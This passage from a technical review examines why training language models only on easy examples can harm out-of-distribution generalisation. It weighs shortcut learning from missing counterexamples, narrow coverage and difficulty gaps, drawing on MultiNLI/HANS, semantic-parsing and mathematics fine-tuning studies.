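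To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built image datasets with equal numbers of counterexamples and other examples. They then duplicated the other examples until there were ten for every counterexample. Copying an example does not change the maximum-margin solution, but the networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature.

Their other failure mode, geometric skew, affects the maximum-margin solution itself. It arises because the core feature is clearer in some examples than in others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that a linear classifier using only core features needed larger weights to separate more examples. They suspect this is because larger samples include more rare, difficult cases. Counterexamples are few, so small core weights are enough to separate them, and the classifier can rely largely on the spurious feature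 for the other examples.

Suppose that in the two-feature example, every training counterexample has an unusually clear core feature, of size 2, while the other examples keep a core feature of size 0.5. The conditions become 0.5*c* + *s* ≥ 1 and 2*c* − *s* ≥ 1. The shortest solution is *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, whereas using the core feature alone would require a weight of 2. This model labels every training example correctly, including the counterexamples. But a new counterexample with an ordinary core feature has a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model gets it wrong.

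If an easy subset keeps only the obvious counterexamples, a model trained on it can therefore still rely on the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues also bound the spurious weight. Let *r* be the length of the core weights needed to separate the counterexamples alone, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. For a spurious feature of size 1, and leaving out small correction terms, the maximum-margin solution satisfies

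1 − 2√*r* ≤ *s* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

When *r* is close to 0, the spurious weight is close to 1 or higher, so reversing the spurious feature can turn a margin of 1 into a margin of −1. When *r* is 1, the spurious weight is 0. In between, the bounds on the weight are loose. In the modified example, *r* is 0.25, which allows a spurious weight anywhere from 0 to 3.

### Removing counterexamples from MultiNLI and QQP

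Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how much real models depend on counterexamples. In MultiNLI they found 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261, presumably because they matched words differently. In QQP, Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but are not duplicates.

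They first fine-tuned five models on each full dataset for up to 20 epochs and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Model | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

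Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points but made little difference on PAWS. This could mean that pretraining teaches models enough about sentence structure to handle HANS without help from the fine-tuning data.

Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. Removing the same number of random examples did not change accuracy on HANS.

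This is strong evidence that the models' success on HANS came from particular training examples. Tu and colleagues also avoided a weakness in Reif and Schwartz's tests on flagged items, because they used counts of shared words to choose what to remove, rather than a model's failures. However, 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so they must have removed many pairs with high but incomplete overlap as well as the 727.

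In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues removed far fewer examples. They first trained BERT-base on QQP together with three NLI datasets, which raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed either counterexamples or the same number of random examples from one dataset at a time.

| Examples removed | Accuracy on PAWS (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3 |
| 228 QQP counterexamples | 38.2 |
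| 727 random MultiNLI pairs | 45.0 |
| 727 MultiNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |

The 228 counterexamples are about 0.06% of QQP, yet removing them cancelled most of the benefit of the extra datasets. Accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 91.3%. PAWS has only 677 test pairs, so the gap between removing counterexamples and removing random pairs is about 41 pairs. The counterexamples in MultiNLI, a dataset for a different task, did not make up for the missing ones in QQP.

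Models need more counterexamples when the counterexamples are more complicated. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, they struggled to reach about 90% even with all 11,990 training pairs. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words, and the two sentences in a pair often differ only in the position of two words. The few hundred counterexamples in QQP may be too few to teach such distinctions.

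The results on the three parts of HANS fit the same account. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI contradict only the general word-overlap rule, and RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the part of HANS that tests this rule. MultiNLI has few counterexamples for the other two parts, and the model scored lower on both, with 70.0% on complete phrases and clauses and 63.9% on unbroken word sequences.

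Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs significantly improves its performance on HANS. This slow learning resembles statistical skew, but neither result shows that it has the same cause. Extra epochs can help only if the training set still contains counterexamples.

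### What pretraining contributes

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from a few counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. A more controlled test in *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) partly supports and partly qualifies this conclusion.

Warstadt et al. (2020) built 20 classification tasks in which either of two rules predicts the label of every training sentence. One rule is linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The other is about surface form, such as whether the sentence contains "the". After fine-tuning, they tested each model on sentences where the two rules disagree. They compared RoBERTa-base, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion words in pretraining, with 12 versions they pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words.

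When only one rule fitted the training data, most of the models learned it, even when it was linguistic. But when both rules fitted the data, the models with less pretraining mostly used the surface rule, even if they could learn the linguistic one. Only RoBERTa-base regularly used the linguistic rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small part of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule.

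| Words seen in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which models began to switch to the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partly switched at 0% |

Pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs to learn the intended rule. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed just 10 among 10,000 training sentences. With enough pretraining, a model sometimes needs none, when its biases happen to suit the task. For example, RoBERTa-base usually classified sentences by a linguistic feature rather than by the presence of "the", even though "the" predicted every training label. But it had a strong bias towards classifying sentences by whether they were in title case.

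NLI is a harder case because its core feature combines grammar, word meaning and world knowledge. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data before they represent such a feature and rely on it over others.

Chiang's theory of why pretraining weakens simplicity bias does not cover training sets without counterexamples either, because it assumes that the spurious word sometimes predicts the wrong label. Without counterexamples, the word predicts every label correctly. An estimate of the word based on its context cannot be more informative than the word itself, so the data give the model no reason to prefer the estimate.

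Fine-tuning can also undo what a model learned in pretraining. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) phrased the task as filling in a missing word and found that pretrained models relied much less on word overlap before fine-tuning than after it. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values reduced this effect. Training only on easy examples can make it worse, because the loss does not rise when a model replaces a sound rule with a shortcut that fits those examples equally well.

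Chance can determine which rule a model learns when the training data do not. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but from 0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object. The full MultiNLI training set contains counterexamples, but evidently too few to lead every run to the same rule.

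### Whether a better learner could manage without them

Easy examples still contain the core feature, so a better learner could in principle use it and ignore the shortcut. If the core feature in the two-feature example had a size of 1.5 instead of 0.5, a model trained only on easy examples would put more weight on it than on the spurious feature and would get every counterexample right. Without counterexamples in training, the outcome depends on which feature the model already tends to use, because the labels can no longer correct a reliance on the wrong one.

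Earlier work described in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that two factors predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. Without counterexamples, the data provide no evidence for preferring the core feature, so which feature the model relies on depends on how easily it can extract each one.

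*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that a preference for the maximum margin can make a linear model depend more on a shortcut than on a core feature, even when the core feature predicts every label. It recommends training models to give all examples similar margins, and reports that this reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without using shortcut labels.

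In the two-feature example, the margins on the full dataset are 0.5*c* + *s* and 0.5*c* − *s*, which are equal only if the spurious weight *s* is zero. On the easy examples alone, every margin is 0.5*c* + *s*, so the margins are equal whatever the weights are. The remedy depends on comparing counterexamples with other examples, so it cannot work on an easy-only set like this one.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B on 200 examples of an unknown function with two inputs. In every example, the answer equalled both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2. When they tested the model on inputs where the two rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, its answers followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Both rules fit the training data equally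 well, but information from outside the labels can favour one over the other.

They then added a hint about which input mattered to each training example, but this did little, and accuracy on the intended rule stayed between 37% and 56%. Next, they also changed the loss to reward the model for giving the training answer after a correct hint and penalise it for giving that answer after a misleading one. Accuracy rose to between 96.3% and 100%, even though the test questions contained no hints. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studies the same kind of ambiguity in models that learn from examples in a prompt. Instructions could steer which rule these models chose, particularly if the models had been trained to follow instructions.

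Describing the intended rule in words helped much less on NLI. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI and tested them on the non-entailed half of HANS. The stronger method raised LLaMA's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.5% and Qwen's from 45.1% to 50.3%. On entailed pairs, both models scored about 99% with or without it. The description was evidently a poor substitute for the missing counterexamples, perhaps because "compare the meanings" is much harder to specify than "use the first number".

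## Narrow coverage and the difficulty gap as other explanations

An easy subset can be poor training material even when no spurious feature is involved. Besides lacking the counterexamples found in a random subset, it may contain sentences that are too alike, so the model never trains on some constructions in the test. Its examples may also be easier than those in the test, and models may improve mainly on examples about as difficult as those they trained on.

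Coverage is too narrow if, for example, an easy NLI subset contains hardly any conditionals. A model trained on it may never learn that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" leaves open whether the artist slept. There is a difficulty gap if the subset has plenty of conditionals but every pair needs only one inference, while the test pairs need three. Either problem could occur in a dataset without artefacts.

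### Easy examples that are too much alike

The evidence on coverage comes mostly from semantic parsing, in which a model translates a sentence into a database query or a short program. This is a language understanding task, but its output is a sequence instead of one of two or three labels. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) trained small models from scratch on three semantic parsing datasets in natural English. ATIS contains questions about flights, and SMCalFlow contains requests from conversations, many about calendars. SMCalFlow-CS is a version of SMCalFlow whose test requests combine skills that mostly appear separately in the training data.

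They turned each sentence into a vector with a pretrained encoder, grouped the vectors into 100 clusters and measured a sentence's difficulty by its distance from the centre of its cluster. "Create a new appointment tomorrow" is easy by this measure, while "Add a beer festival in Denver to be for all weekend next week" is hard. They then trained models on different quarters of each dataset for the same number of steps. The easiest quarter gave the worst accuracy on all three datasets.

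| Dataset | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 40.9 | 52.3 | 48.1 |
| SMCalFlow | 37.4 | 46.4 | 43.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS | 36.7 | 38.4 | 39.4 |

Models did best with examples of medium difficulty on ATIS and SMCalFlow, and with the second-easiest group on SMCalFlow-CS, so the hardest quarter was not the best either.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the easiest examples did not cover enough of the language in each dataset. They did not check this by counting constructions, but narrow coverage follows partly from their difficulty measure. It rates sentences near the centre of a cluster as easiest, and these resemble many others, so the easiest quarter is bound to be repetitive. On a data map, by contrast, an unusual sentence can be easy if its meaning is clear. The result is therefore better evidence about typical examples than about easy-to-learn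 ones.

Models trained on the easiest quarter scored 11.4 points below those trained on the hardest on ATIS and 9.0 below on SMCalFlow, where the test is in-distribution (ID), but only 1.7 below on SMCalFlow-CS. Narrow coverage can evidently do as much damage ID as out-of-distribution (OOD), whereas reliance on a shortcut usually doesn't show up on an ID test. By this criterion, the WinoGrande result of Swayamdipta and colleagues could well be a coverage problem, since training on the easiest third reduced accuracy more ID than OOD. However, the ID test was filtered, so a shortcut would have shown up there too. Reif and Schwartz's MultiNLI result looks much more like a shortcut, because accuracy fell slightly on ordinary pairs and collapsed on HANS.

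Whether simple training examples cover enough depends on the test. In one synthetic task, a model translates commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. When the test used a familiar verb in structures where the model had not seen it, training on shorter, simpler commands raised accuracy from 16.7% with a maximum length of 500 words to 47.3% with a maximum of 62. But when the test commands were up to twice as long as any in training, models trained on commands of up to 250 words scored over 80%, compared with about 15% for a limit of 62.

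### Easy-only training on generated data

İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used two datasets generated by rules, so crowdworkers' habits cannot explain a loss on either one. Generating the data this way also avoids most labelling errors. In CFQ, the model turns questions such as "Did a male film director produce and edit M1?" into database queries. In COGS, it turns sentences into logical formulas. Both test sets contain new combinations of parts seen in training.

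They adapted the data map to these longer outputs by taking the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the pieces of the correct output, then averaging over epochs. They also adjusted each subset to keep the full vocabulary. The table shows accuracy after training a new model from scratch.

| Training data | CFQ (%) | COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-learn third | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous third | 17.7 | 3.3 |
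| Hard-to-learn third | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| Random third | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| All data | 38.7 | 42.5 |

Training on the easy third instead of a random third lowered scores by 21.8 points on CFQ and 18.7 on COGS, compared with 1.7 on the Winograd Schema Challenge. The easy third of CFQ and COGS probably lacked some of the structures that the tests required, since missing words cannot explain the drop. Training on ambiguous examples also gave much worse results than training on random ones for these two datasets, although it had given the best OOD results on the crowdsourced datasets.

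Generated data can still contain shortcuts. If a word appears in only one position in the training set, a rule that ties the word to that position fits every example. A small uniform subset will contain more such coincidences. So the experiment rules out writers' habits and most wrong labels as causes, but not every spurious feature.

Both semantic-parsing studies probably overstate how much coverage matters for a model such as RoBERTa, which learns a great deal of grammar before fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues repeated one experiment with T5, a pretrained model, increasing the number of distinct place names in the training data no longer helped consistently.

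### Simple and hard items in the same NLI dataset

Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, come closer to the classic setting. Their benchmark has 36 NLI datasets, each covering one linguistic phenomenon, such as negation, puns or knowledge of how named things are related. They split each dataset into a simple and a hard part using PVI, the measure of usable information. Then they took a RoBERTa model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and FEVER, fine-tuned it on one part and tested it on both.

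These are the results for relational knowledge:

| Trained on | Tested on simple items (%) | Tested on hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple items | 83 | 38 |
| Hard items | 53 | 98 |

The model trained on simple items scored 60 points lower on the hard test than the model trained on hard items. Models failed to transfer between the two levels on 58.3% of the phenomena (21 of 36). They transferred well in both directions on 22.2%, including conditionals and comparisons, and on about 14% they transferred only from simple to hard.

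These figures fit both explanations that don't require a spurious feature, but relational knowledge is a strange example of difficulty. A model trained on the "hard" items got 98% of them right, while the other model got 83% of the simple items right. The hard items must follow a regular pattern that differs from the one in the simple items.

The two parts may contain different proportions of each label. The relational-knowledge dataset averaged only 0.05 bits of usable information, so the scoring model gained almost nothing from the inputs overall. If its predictions barely changed with the input, an item's PVI would depend mainly on its label. The split would then put most items with one label in the simple part and most of the others in the hard part, and a model could score well on a part by learning its most common label. This is a conjecture, because a near-zero average can also come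 from confident right and wrong predictions that cancel out. Counting the labels in each part could settle it.

Shortcuts may also explain some of the failures to transfer. Chen and Gao trained a hypothesis-only model on every dataset, and on a third of the phenomena both it and the full model reached high accuracy. They did not equalise artefacts between the simple and hard parts, so the full model could have learned an artefact that works in one part but misleads it in the other.

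### Whether coverage can explain the errors on HANS

After training only on the easy part of MultiNLI, Reif and Schwartz's model was almost always right on the entailed half of HANS and almost always wrong on the non-entailed half. Both halves use short sentences about doctors, actors and judges, with many of the same constructions. If the model had simply seen too few passives or relative clauses in training, it should have made errors on both halves. Unfamiliar constructions might make a model default to one answer, but defaulting to "entailment" whenever the words overlap is itself a shortcut.

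The two explanations are harder to separate when the counterexamples are also the only examples of a construction. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, for example, removing the 228 QQP counterexamples lowered accuracy on PAWS. Both explanations predict this loss, because those pairs contradicted the word-overlap rule and also provided most of the model's training evidence that changing word order can change the meaning.

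A more informative test would add pairs to an easy subset that have the unfamiliar construction but fit the shortcut, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Coverage would be part of the problem if those pairs improved performance on the non-entailed half of HANS, but not if only counterexamples to the shortcut did.

### Gains close to the training difficulty

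The most detailed evidence on the difficulty gap concerns question answering, reasoning and mathematics, not classic NLU. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues used item response theory to divide each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine levels and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

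The gains were largest at difficulty levels close to the training level and shrank with distance. Far from the training level, accuracy could fall below that of the original model, whether the test items were easier or harder. On the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but deteriorated from the middle of the scale upwards. On the reasoning tasks in BBH, training on the hardest levels made models worse at easy questions.

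Not every benchmark showed the pattern. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning on one difficulty level barely changed performance on the others. On GSM8K's word problems, Qwen models generalised moderately well across levels, while Llama models mostly did not.

Wrong labels do not seem to be the cause. The researchers checked the hardest level of each benchmark and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five wrong answers, less than 4% of that level.

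The comparison with the original model doesn't include a control trained on a random subset of the same size, so it cannot show how much of a loss comes from choosing easy items and how much from fine-tuning on a small set. The levels contained about 76 items for MuSR and about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro, and the models trained on them for five epochs. Kordi and colleagues left two other benchmarks out of their main results because the models learned too little from levels of fewer than 55 items.

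Sorting examples by difficulty can also sort them by task. If some BBH tasks are easier than others, the easiest level will contain more examples from those tasks. Poor transfer to the hardest level could then be due to narrow task coverage. Separating the effects of coverage and difficulty would require sorting examples by difficulty within each task.

In NLI, measuring difficulty with a model can also make the difficulty-gap explanation circular. The non-entailed half of HANS is very difficult by a model-based score, although people find it no harder than the other half. A model trained on easy data therefore faces a large difficulty gap. But the word-overlap shortcut probably makes these examples difficult for models, so calling the failure a difficulty gap would only restate it.

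The older results also do not fit a simple rule that training and test difficulty should match. Training on the lowest-confidence third of WinoGrande gave better accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge than training on a random third, even though that test was easier than the in-distribution test. Training on the hardest 40% of MultiNLI did sharply reduce average accuracy, which is consistent with a difficulty gap, but wrong labels among the hardest examples could also explain the drop.

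### A generalisation gap and an extrapolation gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a reason why neither very easy nor very hard data should be best. Their experiments concern mathematics and science questions. They divide the loss in performance into two parts:

- The generalisation gap is the difference between how well a model does on its training examples and how well it does on new examples of the same kind. It shrinks as the dataset grows.
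- The extrapolation gap comes from the difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it.

If the test is hard, a model trained on easy examples has to extrapolate across a large gap in difficulty. Training on hard examples narrows that gap, but the model may have to change more to fit them, and with few examples those changes may not generalise to new items.

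They express this with a standard type of bound from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the *n* training examples,

test loss ≤ training loss + *C*√[(KL + ln(1/*δ*) + 2.5 ln *n* + 8) / (2*n* − 1)] + *C* × TV

The losses are averages over the randomness of training, and *C* is the largest possible loss on one example. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far fine-tuning moves the distribution of the model's weights from the pretrained one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of examples. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

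The best choice can change with the amount of data. As an invented example, let *C* be 1 and *δ* be 0.05, and suppose that easy data have a KL of 100 and a TV of 0.5, while hard data have a KL of 1,000 and a TV of 0.2.

| Training data | 1,000 examples | 128,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 | 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52 |
| Hard | 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92 | 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 |

In each sum, the generalisation term comes before the extrapolation term. The bound is lower for easy data with 1,000 examples and for hard data with 128,000.

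The bound does not prove that real models behave this way, because it is only an upper limit on the loss and can fall without the loss falling. Liu and colleagues also point out that the link between harder data and a larger KL is their interpretation and does not follow from the mathematics. TV does not measure how difficult the missing examples are. If the test covers a whole dataset, training on its easiest third or its hardest third gives the same TV of 2/3. The extrapolation term therefore describes missing coverage as much as a gap in difficulty.

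Their main experiments fit the interpretation better than the bound requires. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on mathematics problems from seven difficulty ranges, using between 1,000 and 128,000 examples, and measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. For a given amount of data, accuracy rose with the difficulty of the training problems, peaked and then fell. The peak moved towards harder problems as the amount of data grew.

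The shift also appeared with other difficulty measures. When they sorted problems by how often a stronger model failed on them, the best range moved from failure rates below 25% to rates between 25% and 50%. They found similar trends with a Llama model and with science questions.

Size does not fix the best level across datasets, however. The table shows accuracy after training on each third of three datasets.

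| Dataset | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 problems) | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000 problems) | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000 questions) | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

OpenMath's thirds are about twice as large as OpenR1-Math's, yet its easy third was the best. "Easy" is relative to each dataset, so the easy third of one may be as hard as the middle third of another.

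To see where the losses came from, Liu and colleagues generated school-style arithmetic problems with a chosen number of operations. They trained a model on problems with two to eight operations, then fine-tuned it at one difficulty level. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy tests but reduced it on harder ones. Fine-tuning on too few very hard problems reduced accuracy at every level. The generated problems have no crowdsourced artefacts, so the drop on harder tests after easy fine-tuning is fairly good evidence that easy-only training can reduce accuracy on harder items even without such artefacts.

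### Harder versions of the same problem

If harder examples also have different constructions, a test of difficulty also tests coverage. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this by using templates for mathematics problems that fix the logic of a problem while varying its names, numbers and other details. In one template, the problem is to work out how long someone needs to peel and sauté a quantity of food. The study scored the difficulty of each version by how far the model's internal state while answering was from its state when it answered other versions correctly.

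They collected up to 10,000 versions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, split them into three equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. The test problems came from other templates. The last three columns cover only test problems that the original model got wrong.

| Fine-tuned on | All test problems | Failed, easier | Failed, medium | Failed, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
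| Nothing | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Easier versions | 72.9 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 36.8 |
| Medium versions | 81.1 | 75.9 | 85.7 | 53.4 |
| Harder versions | 83.0 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

Training on the easier versions left a large performance gap on the harder problems, while training on the harder versions generalised well to easier ones. All three groups used the same kinds of problem, so narrow coverage of problem types is unlikely to be the cause. The groups could still differ in the numbers they cover, and a model never trained on awkward arithmetic may fail at it.

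Even the "easier" problems here were hard for the model, which had failed on every training problem. The experiment therefore compares moderately hard data with very hard data, and provides little evidence about examples that a model gets right from the start. This may be one reason why hard data transferred to easier problems so much better than in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*.

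*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels could also solve simple problems, but models trained on easier levels did not generalise to harder ones.

The task may determine how far training at one level helps another. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measure this by comparing gradients. If *gᵢ* and *gⱼ* are the gradients of the loss on levels *i* and *j*, the relative transfer from *j* to *i* is

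Re(*i*, *j*) = (*gᵢ* · *gⱼ*) / (*gᵢ* · *gᵢ*)

For a small step, a value of 1 means training on level *j* reduces the loss on level *i* as much as training on level *i* itself, and a negative value means training on level *j* increases the loss on level *i*. Ding and Ye found strong transfer from the hardest Sudoku puzzles to easier ones, but much weaker transfer for programming tasks and generated arithmetic problems.

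A low relative transfer does not show why training fails to transfer. In the two-feature logistic regression, where the core feature has size 0.5 and the spurious feature has size 1, the relative transfer at the start of training from an example that fits the shortcut to a counterexample is (0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 1) = −0.6. The spurious feature causes all of this conflict, but someone who saw only the gradients could mistake it for the effect of a difficulty gap.

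### When easy data are nearly as good as hard data

The main evidence against a large difficulty gap also comes from question answering and mathematics. Hase and colleagues trained models on easy or hard questions and tested both on hard ones. They calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

Recovery = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test. If the untrained model scores 50%, the easy-trained model 58% and the hard-trained model 60%, recovery is 80%.

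Recovery was usually between 70% and 100%. With Llama 2 70B and a few worked examples in the prompt, easy and hard examples were equally useful on ARC and on a set of high-school and college science questions. The result held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and for several training methods. It was weaker on GSM8K, although easy data were still as good as hard data when the test included questions of all difficulties.

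Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples help the model use knowledge it already has, without teaching it new skills. The examples did more than show the answer format, because trivially simple questions in the same format worked less well. If they are right, the difficulty of the training questions matters little, because the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining.

This is compatible with the finding that easy-only training can cause a collapse on HANS. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the easy and hard questions mostly came from the same benchmark, and nobody had built the hard questions to defeat a shortcut, so a cue in the wording of the answers could help on both. HANS tests what happens when such a cue reverses.

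The experiments also used very little training data, with eight to ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for the methods that adjusted weights. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so they cannot overwrite a sound rule learned in pretraining. Reif and Schwartz, by contrast, fine-tuned on nearly 310,000 easy MultiNLI pairs. Liu and colleagues also found easy data most useful when the training set was small, as it was in these experiments.

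Recovery also does not compare easy data with a random subset, only with hard data and with no data. If the hard questions were noisy or otherwise poor for training, easy questions could recover 100% of the hard questions' benefit and still do worse than a random mix.

Hase and colleagues' results conflict more directly with those of Kordi and colleagues in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, since both studies use ARC and GSM8K. Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to how difficulty is measured. If human ratings don't match what is hard for models, a test that humans rate as hard will include many questions that are easy for a model. But this cannot be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with a difficulty measure based on model performance.

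The size of the gap is a more convincing reason. Hase and colleagues usually compared the easier and harder ends of a benchmark and left out the middle, which is a coarser division than ten levels. When they widened the gap, the easier examples helped clearly less. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples provided 74% of the benefit of college examples, while third-grade examples still provided 57%.

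The training method probably matters too. Kordi and colleagues updated all the model's weights for five epochs, which gives a model more opportunity to lose earlier learning than prompting does. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simpler planning problems improved results on more complex ones with every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is the method used for most of the NLU results on easy examples.

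Later work has not settled whether easy or hard data are better. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compares five earlier studies, of which two favour easy data, two favour hard data and one found that models did best when training and test difficulty matched. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested both extremes in mathematics, using a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Very easy and very hard problems could both be useful for training, but models trained on either alone generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

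### Matching easy subsets on one property at a time

None of these studies varies artefacts, coverage and difficulty separately. An experiment on MultiNLI could do so by starting with an easy subset and a random subset of the same size and label proportions. Researchers would then build three more subsets, each matching the random subset on one of the three properties and the easy subset on the other two. The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, predicts that each change would restore OOD accuracy.

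| Property matched to the random subset | Shortcut | Narrow coverage | Difficulty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of counterexamples | Yes | No | No |
| Range of constructions, topics and lengths | No | Yes | No |
| Difficulty | No | No | Yes |

Further subsets matched on two properties would show whether the causes reinforce each other. The main cause may differ between test sets, so the tests should include an ordinary NLI dataset from another source, a set of harder pairs without known artefacts, and HANS.

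Difficulty is the hardest property to match. Counterexamples tend to have low confidence scores, so matching on confidence would tend to remove the examples that the first comparison needs. Researchers could instead measure difficulty by the share of people who answer correctly, or by the confidence of a model trained on data in which the shortcut is right only half the time. They would also need to check the labels for errors, since an easy subset usually has fewer than a random one.

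MultiNLI has too few easy counterexamples to the word-overlap rule to test these explanations, but people could write more. For example, "The dog chased the cat" does not entail "The cat chased the dog". This pair breaks the rule, but its meaning is obvious and its construction is among the most common in English. If adding a few hundred such pairs to the easy subset restored accuracy on the passives and relative clauses in HANS, neither narrow coverage nor a difficulty gap could explain most of the original loss.

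## Why easy examples still matter and hard ones can do harm

Although easy subsets lack counterexamples, varied sentences and difficult items, discarding them can also do harm. Some results seem to support discarding them, as training on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande or QNLI gave better OOD accuracy than training on the whole dataset. But a model trained on too few easy examples may learn nothing at all. Many hard examples also have wrong labels, some damage what a pretrained model has already learned, and some teach the same shortcuts that easy data leave uncorrected.

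### Training that never gets started

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ever smaller sets of the most ambiguous WinoGrande puzzles, from the top half down to the top 1%. The model did well on both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests when trained on the top quarter or more, but stayed at chance with the top 17% or less, even after random restarts. Random subsets of similar size failed only at 1%, so size alone was not the problem.

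They then replaced a tenth of the 17% subset, about 690 of its 6,900 puzzles, with easy-to-learn ones. The model now learned, and it beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size on the ID test. On the OOD test, it only matched that model or fell below it, whereas training on the ambiguous third had beaten training on a random third by 2.0 points. Replacing too many puzzles with easy ones lowered accuracy again.

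The experiment does not identify the cause. One possibility is that puzzles on which a model's answer keeps changing during training push its weights in conflicting directions, so no simple change reduces the loss on most of them. Easy puzzles share more patterns and could push the weights in a consistent direction at the start.

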